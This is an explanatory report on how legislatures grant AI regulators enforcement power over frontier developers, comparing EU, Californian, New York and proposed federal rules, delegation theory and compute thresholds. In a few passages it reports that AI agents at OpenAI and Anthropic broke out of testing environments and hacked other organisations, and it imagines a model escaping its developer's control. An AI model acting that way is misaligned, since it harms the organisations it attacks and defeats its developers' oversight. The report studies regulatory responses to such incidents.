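# Giving AI regulators real enforcement power: how legislatures delegate authority over frontier developers

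## What it means to give a regulator power over AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator with power over these companies can demand their safety records by a deadline, fine a company that refuses, and order it to fix a fault or take its model off the market. Without that power, a regulator can only ask for the records and will see what the company chooses to show.

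On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to compel AI developers to act. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and it had spent the previous year in talks with developers. Christoph (2026) explained in May, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that the office could engage with them only informally until August.

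The European Commission's enforcement powers were soon tested. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, and in October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. It was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which also relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. This caution is official policy. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission guidance page, describes dialogue with providers as the first tool and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Companies in such a dialogue still know that officials can use those powers to demand answers.

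### Why legislatures delegate

Parliaments rarely supervise companies themselves. They usually delegate the job by passing a statute that authorizes another body to make rules, decide cases or enforce the law in their place. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, list four common motives: legislators want expertise, quicker rule-making, promises that people will believe, and someone else to take the blame. The political scientist Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, considers much the same motives and asks how much each explains.

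Majone thought expertise, the obvious reason for legislatures to delegate power to regulators, was an incomplete explanation. Elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and parliamentary committees hire consultants when they need them. A legislature could likewise hire people who know how to test a language model, but it would still struggle to vote on each new test.

Legislatures leave details to regulators because agreement gets harder as a bill becomes more specific and legislators can see who will lose and who will gain. Refining one bill also takes time from others. In AI, the details go out of date as well. A single developer may release several models within a few weeks, whereas the European Commission waited two years after the AI Act passed in 2024 for its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The wait was a deliberate grace period, but models kept changing during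 it.

Majone emphasized commitment most. One parliamentary majority cannot bind the next, so a promise about regulation may last only until the election. Majone's clearest example is the public utility. A company that has built a water or power network cannot move it elsewhere, so politicians are tempted to hold prices below long-run cost. Investors who foresee this will not build. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty US states created utility commissions. According to one historical account that Majone cites, they did so to stop cities from imposing rules onerous enough to deter investment.

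With frontier AI, the public mostly wants protection from the models and worries less about the developer's returns, but the logic of commitment still applies. Enforcing safety rules can delay a release or start a quarrel with a foreign government now, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. Elected politicians tend to drop such policies. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported an example of the pressure they face. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would face consequences.

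The least flattering motive for delegating is to avoid blame. The political scientist Morris Fiorina wrote, in a passage that Majone quotes, that legislators who delegate broadly "avoid or at best disguise their responsibility for the consequences". But Fiorina also argued that broad delegation leaves legislators unsure what regulation they will get, so cautious ones should prefer to delegate narrowly. A statute that required a regulator to prevent "catastrophic risk", without indicating how much risk is too much, would be grounds for suspecting that legislators wanted to avoid blame.

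Different motives for delegating lead legislators to keep different amounts of control over the regulator. Thatcher and Stone Sweet reason that legislators who want to bind their successors will grant wide powers and keep few means of overruling the regulator, while those who are unsure of the right policy will keep strong means of correction. A legislature facing frontier AI has both motives, because it wants enforcement to survive a change of government but has little idea which rules will make sense in three years.

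### Drift and capture

Political scientists describe this relationship in terms from economics. The legislature is the principal, which grants authority, and the regulator is the agent, which uses it. The regulator will develop its own views, including sincere ones about good policy, and these may differ from the legislature's. Drift is the resulting gap between what the legislature wanted and what the regulator does, which can be too strict as well as too lenient. Drift is possible because the statute leaves the regulator a range of choices, called discretion, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet define as the powers granted minus the controls retained. Removing all discretion would defeat the purpose of delegating, since a regulator with no choices to make adds little to the statute.

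The dispute over the escaped agents could produce both complaints. The AI Act exempts research activities. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far, Stanciuc reported. If the Commission presses ahead, some will accuse it of stretching the statute, and if it drops the matter, others will say it abandoned a duty the legislature meant to impose. Deciding which of these would be drift requires knowing what the legislature wanted, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the Act together and may not agree on the answer.

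According to Majone, keeping drift small also involves the expense of choosing agents, monitoring them, and rewarding or sanctioning them. He adds a problem that the economic theory leaves out: elected officials can delegate their powers but not their legitimacy.

Capture, one cause of drift, is a regulator's habit of serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the best-known theory of capture, the economist Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry can profit if officials use that power to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Each decision matters far more to the industry than to an ordinary voter, so the industry follows it closely while the voter has little reason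 to look. Stigler's examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

The evidence in Stigler's paper is thinner than its fame suggests. Stigler compared truck weight limits across the American states in the early 1930s and found that states with longer average rail hauls allowed heavier trucks. Trucks competed less with railways over long distances, so Stigler read the pattern as railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks, so a public-interest explanation fits just as well. Within a decade or so of the paper, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. It is worth checking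 any regulator for capture, but not safe to assume it.

In AI, Stigler's barrier to entry would be safety duties so expensive that only incumbents could meet them. American state legislators have reduced that danger by reserving several of the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. Carrigan and Coglianese also fault Stigler for making little distinction between legislators and officials. The distinction matters in practice because when an industry wins in the legislature, the statute comes out weak, and a perfectly loyal regulator then enforces it without any drift to detect. Leniency can also result from a small staff. Soares reported that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, and a team that size may let cases pass that it would have liked to pursue.

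### Agent or trustee

If drift is the main worry, a legislature should monitor its regulator closely and correct it when it strays. Majone proposed treating the regulator as a trustee when the reason for delegating is credibility. A trustee holds broad authority, more or less permanently, and may use it against the wishes of those who granted it. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone argued that this fiduciary principle should be central to governing such bodies. On this view, distance from politics is valuable because a regulator's commitments are no more credible than a minister's if the minister can overrule it next week.

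Majone gives a British example of what can happen when a regulator is too close to ministers. The first director general of the National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, resigned, allegedly because a minister in the supervising department had pressed the authority to be lenient with a textile firm near his or her constituency. The objection to trustees is that one that misjudges frontier AI will be hard to correct, and some misjudgement is almost certain in such an uncertain field.

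Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that, in general, constraints were more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. This does not fit neatly with the trustee theory, which implies that legislators seeking credibility should attach fewer conditions to the powers they grant. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a review of research on such bodies, found that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice, whether from politicians or from industry.

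The same body can also be both trustee and agent. In Majone's account, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet summarise it, the Commission is a trustee when it enforces competition rules, because that power comes from the EU's founding treaty, and more of an agent when it applies ordinary legislation. The AI Act is ordinary legislation, which the EU's legislators have already amended through a 2026 package called the Digital Omnibus, so the AI Office is closer to an agent. A legislature could make a similar distinction within a single statute. It would supervise the regulator closely on general policy, where mistakes are likely and correction matters, and stay out of individual cases, where a minister's intervention does the most damage.

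### Four powers

Compulsion has four parts, and a statute can grant any one of them without the rest.

The power to make rules lets a regulator fill in what the statute leaves open. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, gives this power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, a state department will annually review the definitions in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, but it can only recommend changes, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill.

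A regulator with the power to obtain information can make binding demands for documents and for access to the model itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents (Article 91) and access to a model for evaluation (Article 92), which can include access to source code.

The power to order or stop includes corrective orders and emergency orders. A corrective order is a binding instruction to fix a stated failure. An emergency order temporarily suspends or restricts a model before the regulator has proved its full case. Article 93 of the AI Act uses milder language, allowing the Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The difference is only in wording, because under Article 101 the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do as requested.

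The power to punish usually means the power to impose civil penalties, which are fines for breaking a regulatory duty that don't require a criminal conviction. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a company breaks the Act's substantive rules, withholds a document, or refuses access to its model. If the cap were much lower for withholding information, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to withhold it.

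A regulator needs information to know what to order, and it needs the power to impose penalties because companies could otherwise treat its orders as requests. When reading a statute, it therefore helps to trace what would happen if a company refused to provide information, follow an order, or pay a penalty.

### What makes frontier developers hard to regulate

American state legislators identify frontier models mainly by computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the usual threshold as more than 10^26 computational operations in training. "Large" frontier developers are those that also meet a revenue test. The federal discussion draft that builds on the state laws sets that test at $500 million a year. The EU places additional duties on providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose systemic risks. European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing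 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

Few companies qualify, so a small office can concentrate on them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should do this. The drawback is that every case is against a famous company, often one with a government behind it, so penalizing one to deter others could cause a diplomatic dispute.

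These companies also know far more about their models than any official does. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the summer's breaches, and the Commission then had to ask them for more detail, including whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. The problem is made worse by how quickly models change, since a developer may replace one, perhaps more than once, before an investigation into it ends.

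The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the EU's powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters are. But Article 93 names no measure stronger than removal from the market, and it contains no express power to halt a training run in another country. A model can do harm before it goes on sale, as the summer's test agents did.

Outside the EU, the powers in force are much narrower. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In New York, the new office will share enforcement of the RAISE Act with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but the Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. At federal level, President Trump's June 2026 executive order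 offers developers a voluntary arrangement under which the government can see certain models up to 30 days before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing.

| Jurisdiction | Who can compel what from frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents and model access, require changes or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
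| California | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework |
| New York | Nobody yet; from January 2027 a state office and the attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois | Nobody yet; from January 2027 the state, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
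| US federal government | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier models; early access is voluntary |
| UK | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier models; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers |

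## Deciding what the law fixes and what the regulator may change

Before granting any of these powers, a legislature has to decide how much of the regulation to write itself. It could put an exact rule in the statute, such as the amount of computing power that makes an AI model a frontier model. It could also leave the rule to the regulator, or let the regulator change it within limits. If the statute fixes the rule, a regulator that disagrees with it can't change it, but the legislature has to pass another statute to correct it. Letting the regulator change the rule allows faster corrections, but the regulator may gradually depart from what the legislature intended.

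Economists have a standard model of this choice. Although its numbers are invented, the model shows how much bias a legislature can tolerate in a regulator before it would do better to write the rule itself.

### The arithmetic of discretion

The economist Bengt Holmström devised the delegation model in the 1970s and 1980s. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the version that later work uses as a benchmark.

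The right strictness for a rule, θ, depends on facts that only the regulator can see, such as how dangerous current AI models are. The legislature wants a strictness of θ but knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants θ + b, where b is its bias, and a positive b means that it prefers stricter rules than the legislature does. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between θ and the strictness of the rule it gets, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

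If the legislature fixes the rule itself, its best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. The average squared distance between 1/2 and θ is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the legislature leaves the regulator free, the regulator always chooses θ + b. The rule then misses θ by b, and the loss is b².

The legislature can also let the regulator choose any rule up to a cap, c. The regulator then picks θ + b when that is below c and picks c otherwise. The cap binds whenever θ is above c − b, so the legislature gets the same rule, c, for every θ between c − b and 1. The best single rule for that range is its midpoint, so the best cap satisfies c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

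Under this cap, when θ is below 1 − 2b, the regulator sets the rule it prefers and the loss is b², which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the average. When θ is higher, the rule stays at 1 − b and the error runs evenly from b too strict to b too lenient, which contributes 2b³/3. The average loss is therefore b² − 4b³/3.

| Legislature's expected loss | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
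| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Discretion up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.075 |

The legislature does better to leave the regulator free than to fix the rule when the bias is b = 0.2, but the reverse is true at b = 0.4. The cap beats both options in each case, though it leaves the regulator much less room as bias grows. The regulator gets its preferred policy in 60% of cases at b = 0.2 and in only 20% at b = 0.4. At b = 0.5 the cap falls to 1/2, and the legislature has no useful discretion left to give.

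Anesi and Seidmann credit Melumad and Shibano with showing in 1991 that, when a legislature cannot pay the regulator for good decisions, more complex schemes do not improve on the best set of permitted choices. One such scheme would be to ask the regulator to report θ and promise to respond in a certain way.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for delegating. If θ could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the best fixed rule would lose 0.333, four times as much as before. A free regulator with a bias of 0.4 would still lose 0.160, so it would now be the better choice.

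So far the regulator has known θ exactly. Suppose instead that an unrestricted regulator makes mistakes, and its choices scatter around θ + b with variance s², so the loss becomes b² + s². With b = 0.2 and s² = 0.05, the loss is 0.090, slightly worse than the fixed rule's 0.083, even though the regulator's bias is small. A regulator aware of its poor information would stay closer to the middle of the scale and do somewhat better. Even so, a legislature that delegates because the regulator knows more needs to ensure that it does, which takes money and staff.

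### Where the model is too simple

The squared loss penalizes a rule that is too strict as much as one that is equally too lenient. Legislators who fear a catastrophe would consider leniency worse, so they would set a fixed rule above 1/2 and accept some excess strictness from the regulator.

The legislature in the model also knows the size and direction of the bias, but a statute may outlast several agency heads appointed by governments with different aims. The model also includes only one decision, while the right level of strictness changes after the law passes, so a cap that was sensible at enactment can be wrong two years later.

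The model also leaves out courts, budget hearings and statutory amendments. Each gives someone a chance to correct the regulator later, so the model overstates how much a drafter has to settle in advance. It leaves out the companies as well, although a real AI regulator learns much of what it knows from them and they have reasons to slant what they tell it.

Anesi and Seidmann also drop the assumption that θ can take any value in a range. In their example, a jury might compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence for murder is unclear, so the judge tells jurors to convict only of an offence they believe the defendant committed. Drafters can likewise sometimes do better with a short menu than with a range. Suppose an AI model is either safe to release or not, so that the right strictness is 0 or 1. A free regulator with b = 0.4 would choose 0.4 or 1.4, with a loss of 0.160. If the statute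 offers only 0 and 1, the same regulator cannot compromise and picks the right one each time, because 0.4 is closer to 0 and 1.4 is closer to 1.

### What legislatures have done

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran built a related model and tested it in *Delegating Powers* (1999) on more than 250 major American laws from the decades after the Second World War. They measured the share of each law's provisions that gave authority to the executive, then lowered that figure for constraints such as reporting duties and time limits. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, and more in complex policy areas, where legislators knew less.

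In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used a cruder measure, the number of words in a statute. They reasoned that, among laws on the same subject, a longer one usually leaves an agency less to decide. They compared health-care statutes across American states and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. Legislatures wrote longer laws when they were in conflict with the executive and had the capacity to write detailed ones. In the American states, they wrote shorter laws when they had another way to correct agencies, such as the power to veto regulations.

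Both books support the model's predictions about conflict and uncertainty. But they measured what legislators wrote and did not test whether the resulting regulation was good, so they cannot confirm that a cap of the right size would have served the public better.

AI thresholds don't fit this pattern well. Few subjects are more uncertain, yet state legislators have kept the power to set the most important number. The most likely explanation is political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The threshold may have been part of the bargain that got a bill passed, and legislators who had negotiated who would be covered had little reason to let a regulator reopen the question.

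### Who may move the compute threshold

Lawmakers identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them because developers can estimate it before training starts, and so know in advance whether the law will apply. A model's capabilities would be a better test of danger, but nobody can measure them until there is a model to examine.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In California only the Legislature can change the figure, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the policy should cover among the first choices the state still faces in carrying out the law.

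The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, uses the same figure. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the figure by regulation but not lower it.

Data published on 4 December 2026 showed the weakness of a fixed figure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described how the company's models had improved during pretraining, the first stage of training. It reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.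 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) noted that some of these models set new performance records.

The threshold still catches some of the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train, according to Our World in Data. But about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no figure, including many of the newest. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A regulator that relied on public estimates could easily be wrong about which models the law covers.

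### What falls below the line

Some legal duties apply to a developer and others to a particular AI model. A company can owe developer duties because of one model even if another of its models isn't covered by the model-specific duties, so having a model that isn't covered does not mean that Anthropic escapes regulation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained or begun to train a single model above the threshold. If it also meets tests for revenue and spending, it must register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess safety measures. A developer with one model above the threshold cannot avoid these duties by training its other models more cheaply.

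The duties are narrower. The safety framework has to apply to each "frontier model" but may leave out the developer's other models. The bill requires a transparency report only before the developer releases a frontier model. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and the incident reports due within 72 hours also concern only frontier models.

A developer could have two equally capable AI models. The older one took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the newer one took 8 × 10^25 because of better algorithms. If the newer model escaped the developer's control, the bill would not require an incident report. If the developer had never trained the older model, it would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under these provisions, however much it spent.

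SB 53 similarly identifies frontier developers by the models they train and requires them to report on those models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

Anthropic probably has at least one model above the compute threshold. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guessed that the largest Claude models exceed 10^26. The company would easily meet the bill's financial tests. The top tier requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that presumably pays for serving customers. But the bill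 applies the financial tests only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

A drafter could drop that condition and cover companies based on size alone. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests, as examples, thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Such a test would cover a large developer even if its training was very efficient. But it would miss a small company that had built something dangerous, and it could burden a large one that had not.

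### The European presumption

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Such capabilities bring extra duties for systemic risk, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.

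The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, its results on capability tests and its number of users. A developer that trains a capable model with less compute therefore cannot count on avoiding the stricter rules. The Commission does not need to designate models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because the presumption already covers them.

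The Commission can raise or lower the figure through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under authority from the legislature. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months, and they can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. Huber and Shipan found a similar pattern in the American states, where legislators who could veto regulations left agencies more discretion.

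A legislature can use a veto to block a regulator's bad change, but not to force a necessary one. The AI Act tells the Commission to update the Act's thresholds when necessary but sets no deadline. If the Commission left a threshold too high for years, Parliament and the Council could complain, but they would have no update to veto.

### A limit on one side

Raising a compute threshold exempts AI models, which makes regulation more lenient. In the terms of Holmström's model, the FRONTIER Act caps strictness at the level Congress enacts and sets no floor. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow". That is true for a regulator that wants to be stricter, but one that wants to be more lenient could raise the threshold by any amount it could defend under the bill's criteria.

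Those criteria fit poorly with a power only to raise the thresholds. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when doing so. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary has no power to lower it. The review that the bill requires every two years covers only whether to raise the figures.

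In the earlier arithmetic, suppose the enacted threshold corresponds to a strictness of 1/2 and the regulator may relax it but never tighten it. A perfectly loyal regulator (b = 0) then produces a loss of 0.042, all of it in cases where the right rule was stricter than the law allowed. A regulator that is too lenient by 0.2 produces a loss of 0.067. Without any limits, its loss would be only 0.040, because even a lenient regulator sometimes wants to tighten a rule. With a floor of 0.2 and no cap, its loss falls to 0.029.

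The cap responds to a real fear that the law will reach too many companies. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a bill with a 10^25 FLOPs threshold, which he attributed to Anthropic. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute leading models use and warned that compliance costs would favour better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

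The comparison is about right for GPT-6 Astra and wrong for most of the year's Claude models. The worry about small companies also depends on what else the law requires. In its June framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining the 10^25 threshold with a second test, which a developer would meet if it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Most start-ups would fall below both figures and stay exempt. McCandlish added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A regulator with unlimited power to lower thresholds could still do what Sacks fears, which is a good reason to limit how far the figure can fall but a weak reason to forbid any reduction.

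Congress also cannot know which way a future regulator will lean, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and each new president could bring in a new Secretary. Theory favours setting both a floor and a cap in that situation. Laussel and Long (2019) found this combination best for voters who write a constitution without knowing what their future leader will prefer, and Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet reached the same result for an executive whose control passes between political factions. These models are stylized, and neither shows where to set the limits for AI. *FRONTIER Act* drafters could nonetheless add a floor without giving up their cap.

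### A sorting rule for drafters

For each item in a bill, a drafter can ask how wide the range of reasonable answers is and how far the regulator's aims might differ from the legislature's. In Holmström's model, the legislature should fix the rule once the gap between their aims reaches half the width of that range. Nobody can measure either quantity for a real statute, but a rough comparison is enough to decide whether to fix most items in law or leave them to the regulator.

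The legislature should decide questions of value, because technical knowledge helps least with them. One such question is how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The statute should also set the regulator's powers and the maximum penalties, partly because courts look for such choices there.

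The law should let the regulator adjust technical settings that will need to change, within upper and lower limits. A compute threshold could start at 10^26, and the regulator could move it anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 by issuing a public rule that gives its reasons. These limits are illustrative, but Anthropic proposes the lower figure and Sacks associates the upper one with leading models. The regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models below the threshold, because even a well-chosen compute figure can be a poor guide to capability. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

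A regulator has far more discretion when it designates developers than when it applies a numerical threshold, because it chooses which tests to run and how to interpret the results. The statute should therefore list the grounds for designation and let developers challenge it. Similarly, Anthropic's framework would have an agency review at least annually which developers the law covers, and would subject the agency's rulemaking to procedural and judicial safeguards.

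Deadlines are useful for decisions that someone would benefit from delaying. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. A deadline has little effect unless the statute also specifies what happens if the regulator misses it.

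The bill handles this well for safety frameworks. It lists their basic contents itself and requires large developers to publish the frameworks a year after enactment, so a delay by the regulator could not postpone the duty. But the largest developers do not have to retain a verification organization until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin. A fixed starting date would close this gap, with a government body doing the testing if no licensed organization existed by then.

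## Choosing where the regulator sits and who can dismiss its head

A legislature also has to decide who will use the powers it grants. California relies on a prosecutor, New York on a new office in an existing department, and the EU on a unit of its political executive. For other industries, the US Congress has often set up a separate commission. These bodies differ in how much they can learn about AI and in how easily a politician can stop a case, above all by dismissing the official in charge.

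### A prosecutor with no specialist regulator

Before SB 53, California considered creating a specialist regulator. An early version of SB 1047, a previous frontier AI bill, proposed a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Under the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of its findings and charged fees. Legislators later removed the division, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. He then convened a working group to develop a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

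The law that followed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), divides the work among three existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

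This arrangement costs little, and its one real safeguard is that Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who dislikes a case cannot dismiss the person bringing it. But nobody has general power to write rules. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as cybersecurity, and no official can specify in advance what an adequate description contains. If the attorney general thinks a framework is too vague, a judge will have to decide whether it is adequate.

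The attorney general also depends on the Office of Emergency Services for incident reports. SB 53 allows that office to share them with other state agencies but does not require it to alert the attorney general. A drafter who copies this model should add that duty. One sign of failure would be several years of reports with no lawsuit and no public statement explaining why.

### A new office in an existing department

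New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law and gave the job of filling in the details to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

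The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), creates an office that reports to the department's superintendent. The office can write rules to implement the Act, and may also consider new duties to report or publish information, such as what a developer learns after an incident. The text does not let the office order a developer to change a model or delay a release.

The office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. Large developers also send it summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. They need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California developers can set any reasonable schedule themselves.

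A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners, down to 5% stakes if the company is privately held. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. The developer also pays a share of the office's costs. The Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, so the system is closer to registration than to licensing.

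The office enforces registration itself and, after notice and a hearing, can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or to correct false information. The attorney general enforces the safety duties in court and can sue a large developer that withholds a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. If the office's officials think a framework lacks substance, they can write a stricter rule or refer the company to the attorney general, but they cannot fine the company.

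With two enforcers, New York can still act if one of them doesn't. New Yorkers elect their attorney general, who could sue a company even if a governor pressed the superintendent to go easy on it. The current attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will rely partly on the office for information. The Act requires the office to consider sending reports to the attorney general but doesn't require it to send them, and California requires less than that.

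An existing department can share its systems with a new office. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points to a platform from financial regulation that could let states share confidential safety reports securely. A department can less easily supply AI expertise, and New York's AI office got its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), a little over three months before the Act takes effect. The department's superintendent also supervises banks and insurers, and the governor can dismiss the superintendent at will. The Act gives the head of the AI office no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

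### A unit of a political executive

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, and a civil servant directs it. The Office has no legal identity of its own, so a fine on a developer is legally a decision of the Commission.

The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. After President Trump's threats over the Google fine, commissioners might drop a sound case against an AI company to protect a trade deal. But a foreign president would probably find a small agency easier to intimidate than the whole Commission.

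### A separate commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, is a standard example of a separate commission. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

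Staggered terms were meant to ensure that a new president inherited most of the members. The party cap let the other party see the commission's work and dissent publicly. A commission acts more slowly than a single head, which matters when a regulator needs to issue an emergency order. It could also be hard to find five people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to the few companies that build it.

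| Body | Who can penalize a company | Who can dismiss the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | Voters, every four years |
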